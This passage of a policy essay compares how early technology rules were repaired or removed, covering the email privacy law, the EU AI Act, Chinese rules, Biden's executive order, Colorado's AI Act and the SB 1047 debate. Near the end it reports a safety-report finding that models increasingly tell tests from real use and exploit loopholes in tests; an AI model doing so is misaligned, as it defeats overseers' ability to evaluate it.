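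It was an easy test in one respect, because all the important changes loosened the rules. Scientists wanted that, and hardly anyone with influence stood to gain from keeping them strict. If an accident had shown that the guidelines were too weak, NIH would have had to impose new burdens on laboratories that had already built their facilities, which might have gone less smoothly.

### Email and the 180-day line

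In 1986, Congress regulated another young technology, email, by passing the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The act governs when officials may obtain stored messages from the companies that hold them. If a provider has stored an email for 180 days or less, officials need a warrant, which a judge will issue only if there is probable cause. If the email is older, they can use a subpoena, which some agencies can issue without a judge's approval.

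The six-month line suited the email of the time. Calabrese (2015), testifying for the Center for Democracy and Technology, explained that storage was very expensive in 1986 and nobody expected providers to keep messages for long. People downloaded their email to their own computers, so legislators assumed that a message still on the server after six months was abandoned. Then storage became cheap, people began to leave years of correspondence with their providers, and the line gave the least protection to most of it.

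In 2013 even the Justice Department agreed that there was "no principled basis" for treating older emails differently, as Elana Tyrangiel told a House subcommittee (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Elana Tyrangiel Testifies Before the U.S. House Judiciary*). Three years later the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require a warrant for all emails (IAPP, *The Email Privacy Act*). The bill then stalled in the Senate over amendments that its original supporters would not accept. McCutcheon (2024) described a decade of failed attempts at reform, and in March 2026 Pell and Salgado still called the rules "frozen in time" (*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*).

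Lack of legislative time doesn't explain this very well. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lists fourteen statutes that changed this section between 1988 and 2018. In 2001, Congress extended the 180-day line to stored voicemail. In December 2016, eight months after the unanimous House vote, it amended the sentence containing the 180-day line to address courts-martial, without removing the line.

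A better explanation for the old rule's survival is that some agencies wanted the access it gave them, even though almost nobody defended it in principle. Techdirt's *House Votes Unanimously In Favor Of Requiring A Warrant To Search Emails* (2016) reports that the tax and securities regulators valued their access to older emails, and that reform kept failing when some part of the administration objected. Tyrangiel gave up the 180-day line but, in the same testimony, asked Congress to protect that access. Her argument had some merit, because civil investigators can't get criminal warrants, and a bankrupt company's email provider may hold the only copy of the evidence.

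Courts did part of what Congress could not. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his provider without a warrant. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, held that people reasonably expect their email to be private, and that the Act is unconstitutional insofar as it lets the government obtain email without a warrant. The court still allowed the emails as evidence because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

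The Justice Department soon began using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its policy in 2013, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016). ZwillGen (2017) reports that by 2017 providers were demanding warrants too. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone location records in *Carpenter*, and McCutcheon argues that the Court's reasoning also covers stored emails.

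The 180-day threshold was still in the U.S. Code in mid-2026, with its wording unchanged. In practice, criminal investigators nearly always get a warrant before obtaining someone's old emails. But that protection depends on one regional court, a departmental policy that a later attorney general could change, and companies' willingness to refuse requests made without a warrant.

This was therefore a real case of legal lock-in, as the rule stood for twenty-four years before an appeals court rejected it. But opponents of AI laws usually fear a burden on industry that nobody can lift, whereas this rule favoured government agencies over the public, and the agencies were well placed to defend it.

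### A European law about uses

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it assumed that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on its use. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, and leave most others largely alone. It had no separate category for a model that can sort applications, write advertisements and help with a chemistry experiment.

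EU governments had begun to add general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT's popularity made these systems the most contested part of the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models until shortly before the final agreement in December 2023. Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

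So the Union corrected a large gap in its law before enacting it. It could do this partly because it was slow. If it had passed the original proposal in 2022, it would have had to amend the law almost immediately. But the correction had political drawbacks. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes that safety advocates who wanted the rules on general-purpose models ended up in the coalition trying to save the whole bill, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. He thought the Act had used up a good deal of political goodwill.

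Most of the high-risk duties, the older part of the design, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Union's institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties through an amending law known as the Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

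Missing standards are a fair reason for delay, since a company can't easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But the delay also came when many European politicians were worried that regulation was holding industry back. It could not have been a response to how the high-risk duties worked, because they had not yet applied to anyone. Companies that had put off preparing saved money that others had spent sooner than necessary, and they may well wait again before the next deadline.

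The duties on general-purpose models, which legislators wrote later and with more knowledge of the technology, had begun to apply in August 2025.

### Two sets of rules in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022. They covered artificial images, voices and text, and required providers to label such material and tell users about it. ChatGPT appeared five days later. According to Neuillé, the regulator had expected the technology to have limited use, but within months the public was adopting it very quickly under a different name. The regulator adopted interim measures on generative AI in May 2023, which took effect that August.

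Neuillé's description of the earlier rules as obsolete seems too strong, because Article 12 of the later measures requires providers to label images and videos as the deep-synthesis rules prescribe. The regulator kept the earlier rules and added to them. It also softened some of the new duties after publishing a draft, and exempted research not offered to the public.

The government could correct its rules easily because one agency wrote both sets and needed no vote in a legislature. Companies, however, had to reconcile two overlapping sets. Of all the early AI rules, these come closest to the NIH guidelines, because the agency learned about the technology and changed its rules quickly. The same power also lets the agency add burdens at short notice, with fewer checks than companies or citizens would have elsewhere.

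### A threshold that depended on the president

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. The compute threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time. The reporting requirement was meant to let officials learn about a new generation of models before anyone knew what those models could do.

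The order's coverage was easy to correct. The commerce secretary had to define which models it applied to and keep that definition up to date, and the 10^26 figure was used only until the secretary did so. If the figure proved poor, the secretary could change it without going to Congress.

But another president could just as easily cancel the whole order. Leicht warned in December 2024 that the order was in danger because safety advocates had failed to protect it from partisan politics. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Nobody had shown that the threshold was in the wrong place or that the reports were useless. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting regulation four months earlier but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because the department would have had to propose the repeal, take comments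 and give its reasons.

California's legislature used the order's 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which became law in 2025, after the order had been revoked.

### Why compute thresholds aged

The European and American thresholds rest on the assumption that the computation used to train a model is a fair guide to what it can do. This was reasonable in 2023. Developers had improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, and a finished model used fairly little computation to answer a question.

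In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its answers improved when it spent longer on them. This extra computation happens when someone runs the model, so it does not add to the total used in training. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. If it writes 100,000 tokens of working instead of 1,000, it uses about a hundred times as much computation on that question, and it may solve a problem that it would otherwise have failed. Running a model many times and keeping the best answer has a similar effect.

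A Chinese model soon showed how much a threshold could miss. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company DeepSeek said that V3 used 37 billion of its parameters (the adjustable settings) for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying those two numbers together and then by six:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

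DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computation set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set as the American one. It then trained V3 to reason at length, which took comparatively little extra computation, and released the result as R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

Some of the newer methods do count towards the European total. According to the explanatory text of the AI Act, the total includes all computation used before release to make the model more capable, such as for fine-tuning or generating artificial training data. It doesn't include computation used to run the finished model. That would be hard to regulate in the same way, because a customer may decide how much computation to use on a question long after the developer has released the model.

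The thresholds also began to cover more models than legislators had in mind. Only a few models had passed 10^25 operations when European negotiators chose that threshold, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counted more than 30 above it by June 2025. As training became cheaper, the threshold included models no longer near the frontier while leaving out some smaller models that were better at reasoning.

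A compute threshold still has some use because it identifies the companies with the largest training budgets. Extra computation at the time of use also costs money for every question, and it improves a strong model more than a weak one. But training computation alone gives legislatures a less accurate measure than it did in 2023.

It therefore matters whether anyone can change the number. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests the model is just as capable. If a statute fixes the number and gives nobody the power to revise it, the number could end up like the 180-day line, which also began as a sensible guess about computers.

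### Colorado's Act, replaced before it began

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated uses of AI, not frontier models. Like the European law, it put duties on "high-risk" systems, in this case those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or a home. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run risk-management programmes, assess the likely effects of their systems, and let people correct errors and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

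Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in the regular session of 2025, and at a special session they postponed that date to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court with the Justice Department's support. A court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer.

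Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. No court had yet ruled on the challenge itself (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company must tell people when it will use an automated system to make an important decision about them, explain a decision that goes against them, and let them ask for a human to review it. The law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws (DLA Piper, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, complained that "many important safety and testing requirements" were gone.

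Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to growing worries about overregulation, citing the federal campaign against state AI laws and the European delay as signs of them.

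The revision took two years of negotiation, and companies that had prepared for Colorado's original law wasted much of their effort. No company ever had to carry out the assessments that law required, so nobody knows whether they would have uncovered much discrimination or merely produced paperwork.

One part of the old law did survive. According to DLA Piper, the legislature largely kept its definition of a "consequential decision".

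### Repair and removal

A government repairs a rule when it changes the rule to fit what it has learned about the danger or about how the rule works. It removes a rule when the people who wanted it lose power or give way. NIH and the Chinese regulator repaired their rules, while Trump's revocation of the executive order was a removal. Colorado's rewrite was also mostly a removal, although the notice duties in the new law may prove to be an improvement. The European delay is partly a repair and partly a removal.

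Several of the best-known early AI rules proved easy to weaken or abolish, sometimes before they had taken effect. People who warn about legal lock-in would not have predicted this. Safety advocates risked losing their rules before they were needed.

A rule's legal form is a better guide to its fate than its date. The gene-splicing guidelines and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act were both written early in a technology's development, but NIH could revise its guidelines by itself, while changing the Act required both houses of Congress. Among the AI rules, an executive order was revoked in a day, while a state statute took two years to replace. Rules that are easy to revise are usually easy to remove as well. The European threshold is a partial exception, because the Commission can change the number but cannot abolish the duties attached to it.

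Legal form doesn't fully explain which rules survived either, since Colorado's Act was a statute and still didn't last. The 180-day line may have outlasted it because agencies had used the line for decades, while nobody in Colorado had yet gained anything from the 2024 Act. Companies could already estimate what the Act would cost them, but the job applicants it might have helped didn't know they stood to benefit. This weakness is worse for laws meant to prevent a catastrophe, because people who are spared an accident rarely find out that they were in danger.

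Leicht concludes instead that advocates should have put more effort into building institutions, because institutions attract less opposition than binding duties. The Biden administration set up the American AI Safety Institute to test models, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025 but did not abolish it. Its survival gives Leicht's view some support, although the institute had no power to compel developers.

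Six cases are too few to refute the claim that early rules get stuck, and the oldest of the AI rules is only four years old. The 180-day line would have looked sensible in 1990. The parts of the AI rules that have lasted best are also the parts one would expect to become locked in. The 10^26 threshold and the term "consequential decision" are still in use, although the duties in Biden's order and much of Colorado's Act are gone.

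The possibility of removal also changes the earlier calculation, in which a legislature either repaired an early rule or was stuck with it. Suppose there is a probability q that politicians repeal the rule before anyone knows whether the danger is real. They have then paid 2 for nothing and are in the same position as if they had waited, so the expected cost is 22 − 16.4k. If r is now the chance of repairing a rule that survives, acting early has the lower expected cost when

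r > 1.14k + 0.14 × q/(1 − q).

With k at 0.5 and no risk of removal, r has to exceed about 57%, as before, for acting early to be better than waiting. If the chance of removal is 50%, r has to exceed about 71%. If the chance of removal is above about 76%, acting early is worse than waiting even if the legislature is certain to repair any rule that survives. This assumes that losing a rule doesn't affect the chance of passing a good one later. It might lower that chance if the rule's opponents are better organised afterwards, or raise it if an accident follows and voters blame the repeal.

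## SB 1047 and the argument in 2024 that it came too soon

Governments weakened or dropped several early AI rules before anyone could see how they worked. California's SB 1047 never took effect. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. The bill is useful mainly for the debate about it, because supporters and opponents were arguing over a specific text, and much of their disagreement was about whether 2024 was too early.

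### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

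The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties.

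Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including the risk after someone had modified the model, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it, but its contents were otherwise largely up to the developer. The developer had to publish a version without trade secrets and other sensitive material, and show the attorney general the full protocol on request.

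Developers would also have had a more general duty to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm or materially helping someone to cause it. Courts would have considered how good a developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Because of that comparison, the standard could have risen with industry practice without a new act, though it could also have stayed low if every company was careless.

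Under the bill, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or use it internally for anything except training and testing. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. They could not punish employees who told the state that a model was dangerous, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

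The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could seek these penalties only if there was actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, but could ask a court for an order against a developer before any harm had occurred.

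SB 1047 combined transparency, audits and liability, but not licensing. Developers would have had to judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued them if they judged badly.

### What the legislature removed, and how it voted

Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state body to oversee developers. Legislators removed it in August 2024 and gave some of its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. According to Pluribus News, they also clarified that companies would face civil penalties only after harm or a threat to public safety.

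According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill's requirement changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care", which is closer to the standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. The amendments also exempted people who spent less than a set amount on fine-tuning another company's model, and no agency could change that amount.

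One requirement had become stricter over the summer. An analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee had proposed starting outside audits in 2028, but the final bill moved the start to 2026.

Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took account of concerns raised by the AI company Anthropic. But in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition complained that developers would still be liable for harm from models that other people built on theirs. The coalition said this would make it impossible to release large models openly.

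Both chambers passed SB 1047 by wide margins. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. To override the veto, supporters would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than they won in August.

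### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued for delay in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He pointed out that SB 1047 would not have applied to any model then available to the public, and that most of its supporters agreed that existing models did not pose the threats they feared. He argued that if later models proved dangerous, legislators could then write a bill based on evidence and aimed at the most likely risks. Congress would probably write that bill, which Ball preferred. If progress stalled instead, as it had after earlier bursts of enthusiasm about AI, California would have taken on the burden of a law it did not need.

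Supporters replied that by the time there was evidence, it would be too late. Ball thought this could be true only if models leapt from being nearly harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe, they were uncontrolled, and governments stayed indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap easiest to believe for cyberattacks. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that had only just learned to find weaknesses might find a valuable and poorly guarded system. He was more sceptical about biological weapons, because making them also takes equipment and practical work that a model cannot supply, but he accepted that a model could help a motivated group.

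Ball considered four ways in which a dangerous model might end up uncontrolled. A company might release the weights of a frontier model from the start, but he thought only a fanatic would spend billions of dollars on a model with catastrophic abilities and then give it away. A company that kept its model private might fail to control it, but it could monitor how customers used the model and cut off dangerous users. Companies such as Meta might copy a dangerous model and publish their version, but they had investors and reputations to protect, and Meta had tested its latest model seriously. Finally, a hostile state might build its own, but a lawsuit by California's attorney general would do little to deter it.

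Ball did not believe that policymakers would be indifferent. When the pandemic began, American governments took control of much of daily life within weeks. The president had emergency powers over industry under the Defense Production Act. California's legislature had nearly enacted SB 1047 without any evidence that AI models could cause a catastrophe, so Ball thought it would surely act if it had some. He concluded that waiting could leave policymakers with no time to act, but that this was unlikely.

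### Other ways to be too late

If waiting fails only when all three conditions hold, Ball needs to refute just one of them, so he can concede the leap. The weak point in his argument is the claim that supporters have to believe all three.

Governments can act too late even when they care about a risk. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in less than seven months, which is quick for a complicated bill. But the audits would have begun almost 23 months after the bill was introduced, and the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, almost 35 months after introduction. If legislators had waited for evidence and then followed the same timetable, the audits would have started after Ball's 6 to 18 months had passed. Legislators might move faster in an emergency, and the president could use existing powers without a new law. Even so,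 supporters only have to believe that a good law would arrive late, which is far more plausible than that governments would be indifferent.

The condition about control has a similar problem. Ball argues convincingly that a typical large company would try to keep a dangerous model under control, but one failure could be enough. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 40%.

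The government's response also depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow. Ball admits that the federal government has struggled with slow crises such as the national debt, but says it reacts forcefully when it feels threatened. A sudden leap in AI's abilities would probably get its attention but leave little time to write a law, while a gradual increase might not alarm anyone enough to use the time available. Waiting works best when the danger grows slowly enough for legislators to respond but still frightens them.

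Ball's argument also requires evidence to arrive before serious harm does. This can happen because developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses those abilities, and a small accident can serve as a warning. Ball expected the federal AI Safety Institute to test the next generation of models before release, but this testing was voluntary. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and keep the results, which would have helped produce the information Ball was relying on.

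Testing can also miss some of a model's abilities. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued for early oversight partly because developers cannot reliably predict what their models will be able to do. Researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered that it reasoned much better when asked to think step by step. If a dangerous ability took that long to find, half of an 18-month window would have passed before anyone knew there was something to regulate.

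In the earlier illustration, Ball's view implies a high k, the chance of passing a good law once the danger is known. With a 20% chance of harm and k at 0.9, waiting is better even if the chance of repairing an early law is 100%. With k at 0.6, acting early is better if the chance of repair exceeds about 68%. Ball's reasons for a high k were mostly about how alarmed governments would be, and he said less about how long they would take to agree on a law.

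### The supporters' case

Wiener wanted to act before AI caused harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen". Like Ball, he preferred a federal law, but he was more doubtful that Congress would pass one. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, he said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had regulated AI safety, but that apart from banning TikTok it had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s.

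Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed the bill. In a statement included in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton recalled that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress, and he called for "legislation with real teeth". The difficulty of predicting progress is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure there will be time to react. It is also a reason to distrust detailed rules, which have to anticipate what developers will do, though this is less of a problem for SB 1047 than for many bills because developers would have written their own protocols.

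In the same release, Wiener described the bill as a light measure that put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund thought that requiring tests would encourage innovation as well as safety.

If companies were already keeping their promises, the law would be a safeguard that placed little extra burden on them, but it would also seem to add little. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. But voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them, and those companies can choose to stop keeping them.

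### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would have had to comply with SB 1047 and already had a safety policy like the ones the bill required. In July 2024, it told the Assembly that it could not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). Its main objection was that this version would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol, even if nothing had gone wrong.

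Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. Its chief executive and other leaders had spent months on the company's own policy, and first applying it to a product still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that legislators who were too specific at that stage risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. It had better evidence than most for this argument from legal lock-in, since it had tried to write such rules itself.

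Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not judge its contents in advance. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic thought this would appeal even to sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in and face the consequences if they were wrong.

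Like any liability rule, this one eases the knowledge problem but works less well for the largest harms, because the people harmed may not be alive to be compensated. A sceptic who chose not to prepare would also risk other people's lives.

Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's proposals, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. They rejected others, such as extending the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The company still worried that the state's power over auditors might be unclear, and that the attorney general might use court orders too freely.

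In the August letter, Anthropic also argued that a law would fill gaps left by voluntary promises. Some companies had no safety policy, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

The letter comes close to restating the Collingridge dilemma. Rapid progress made regulation urgent but also meant that methods for reducing the risks were still changing. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and thought best practices might be settled enough for detailed rules in two to three, so the harm could come before the rules. It therefore favored a law that required a safety process without dictating its contents, with stricter rules to follow once people knew what worked. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time.

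A year later, when Anthropic endorsed a different California bill, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047. That fairly describes parts of the July version but fits the final bill less well, since Anthropic's August letter had praised that version for leaving the details of the protocol to each company.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

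He objected mostly to the bill's design. He said that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it would hold a large system to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for important decisions or with sensitive data.

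These criticisms call for different bills. The law should cover more models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones, but fewer uses if a large model is harmless when it does routine work. A legislature could try to address both criticisms by regulating high-risk uses, as the first draft of the European AI Act did, but someone who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to look for it in a setting the law classifies as high-risk.

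Newsom also wanted a law that could adapt, but he did not mention the bill's provisions for this. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to revise the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member board. Developers would have had to review their protocols annually. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's main effect would have been to make anyone who spent $100 million on a model create, publish and follow a safety plan. That duty depends much less on predicting the technology than Newsom's criticism suggests.

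In one passage, however, Newsom did object to the timing. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his administration. If that evidence was necessary, California would have to wait for it. But he did not say what finding would be enough to justify regulation, or what the state should do if the evidence remained unclear.

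In his veto, Newsom mostly objected to the bill's design, but he also made an open-ended demand for evidence. Legislators can answer the design objections by rewriting the bill, and Newsom promised to work with them on another attempt, but they can meet the demand for evidence only if someone says how much is needed. Ball thought it was safe to wait for signs of danger, whereas Newsom accepted the need for a law but rejected this one.

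### Which later models it would have covered

Later releases offer only a rough test of Newsom's point about small models, because the leading American companies rarely publish how much computation they use. SB 1047 would very probably have covered xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, since outside estimates put its training computation at several times 10^26 operations. xAI started training it before the law would have taken effect, so it might have escaped the duties that applied before training, but not those that applied before release.

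DeepSeek's V3 would not have been covered by the bill. It was trained with about a thirtieth of the operations required for coverage, and DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, less than a fifteenth of the $100 million required. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, would not have been covered either, because the separate threshold for fine-tuning applied only to models built from a covered model.

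OpenAI's o1, released two weeks before the veto, may also have fallen outside the bill. If Ball was right that the bill covered no public model that summer, a reasoning model built from one of those models would have been covered only if the extra training took its total past 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published o1's total. The bill would also not have covered small models that developers train on a large model's answers (distillation), because a distilled model is not a copy of the original.

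R1 partly supports Newsom's criticism, because it nearly matched o1 on some tests and anyone could download it. But a good score in mathematics is not evidence that a model could help cause mass casualties, and nobody has shown that R1 could have caused a critical harm. The bill would still have covered the most expensive models, where a dangerous new ability was most likely to appear first. It would have been much weaker against cheaper models that acquired the same ability later.

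The cost test would also have changed the bill's coverage over time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a developer could expect from a leading chip in 2024. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill would cover the model. If a new chip works twice as fast and rents for the same price, the cost falls to about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover a model of that size. With the new chip, a developer would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

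Unlike the European threshold, SB 1047 would therefore have stopped covering new models of a given size once they became cheap to train. But the $100 million minimum would have limited the state's ability to correct the bill. Even if the Government Operations Agency had lowered the required number of operations, V3 would still have cost too little to qualify. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation.

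The definition of a "derivative" might also have needed correcting, which the agency had no power to do. The bill made developers responsible for altered copies of their models, but a copy fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Read literally, the bill would not have counted a copy altered that cheaply as a derivative. The original developer would probably still have been responsible, because its protocol had to deal with later modifications and a court could find that its own model had materially enabled the harm.

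## How much evidence lawmakers should wait for

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without saying how much evidence of danger a legislature needs before it acts. Researchers argued about that question for the next year.

In January 2025, 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first *International AI Safety Report*, which describes an "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances so fast that governments must decide what to do before scientists have gathered much evidence about the risks. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could catch them unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

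This resembles the Collingridge dilemma but gives a different reason to fear delay. Collingridge expected interests to grow up around a technology and resist control. Bengio's group worried more that the danger would arrive before anyone was ready for it. Faster research might help people prepare, but it would do little about an industry powerful enough to block a law.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that early action can entrench ineffective measures, a form of legal lock-in. It found growing evidence of some harms, including cyberattacks in which criminals and state-linked groups used AI tools. But it also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because more models could tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits will therefore learn more about harm that has already happened,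 but it may not get better warning of future harm.

### A high standard for laws that are hard to undo

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Its central claim, as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), is that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The paper sets four milestones for researchers: listing the ways AI can cause harm, studying how much AI adds to each risk beyond what existing technology makes possible, listing the available policies, and drawing up a plan that matches policies to different conditions in society.

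The word "committal" makes the claim more reasonable than a general demand for proof, because it means the most evidence is needed where a law would be hardest to correct. Collingridge might have agreed with that. However, passing no law can also be committal if companies and customers come to depend on the technology in the meantime, and a standard that applies only to laws doesn't account for this.

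Casper and colleagues complain that the milestones are easy to agree with but too vague to use. For example, they argue that a public database of AI risks that already existed when the article appeared could reasonably count as meeting the first milestone. But without a clear threshold, opponents of a law can always say that researchers haven't reached the milestones. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. A note added later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but still didn't name them. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but Robert Kehoe's work on lead shows why readers would want to know about them.

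### Why the evidence may not arrive by itself

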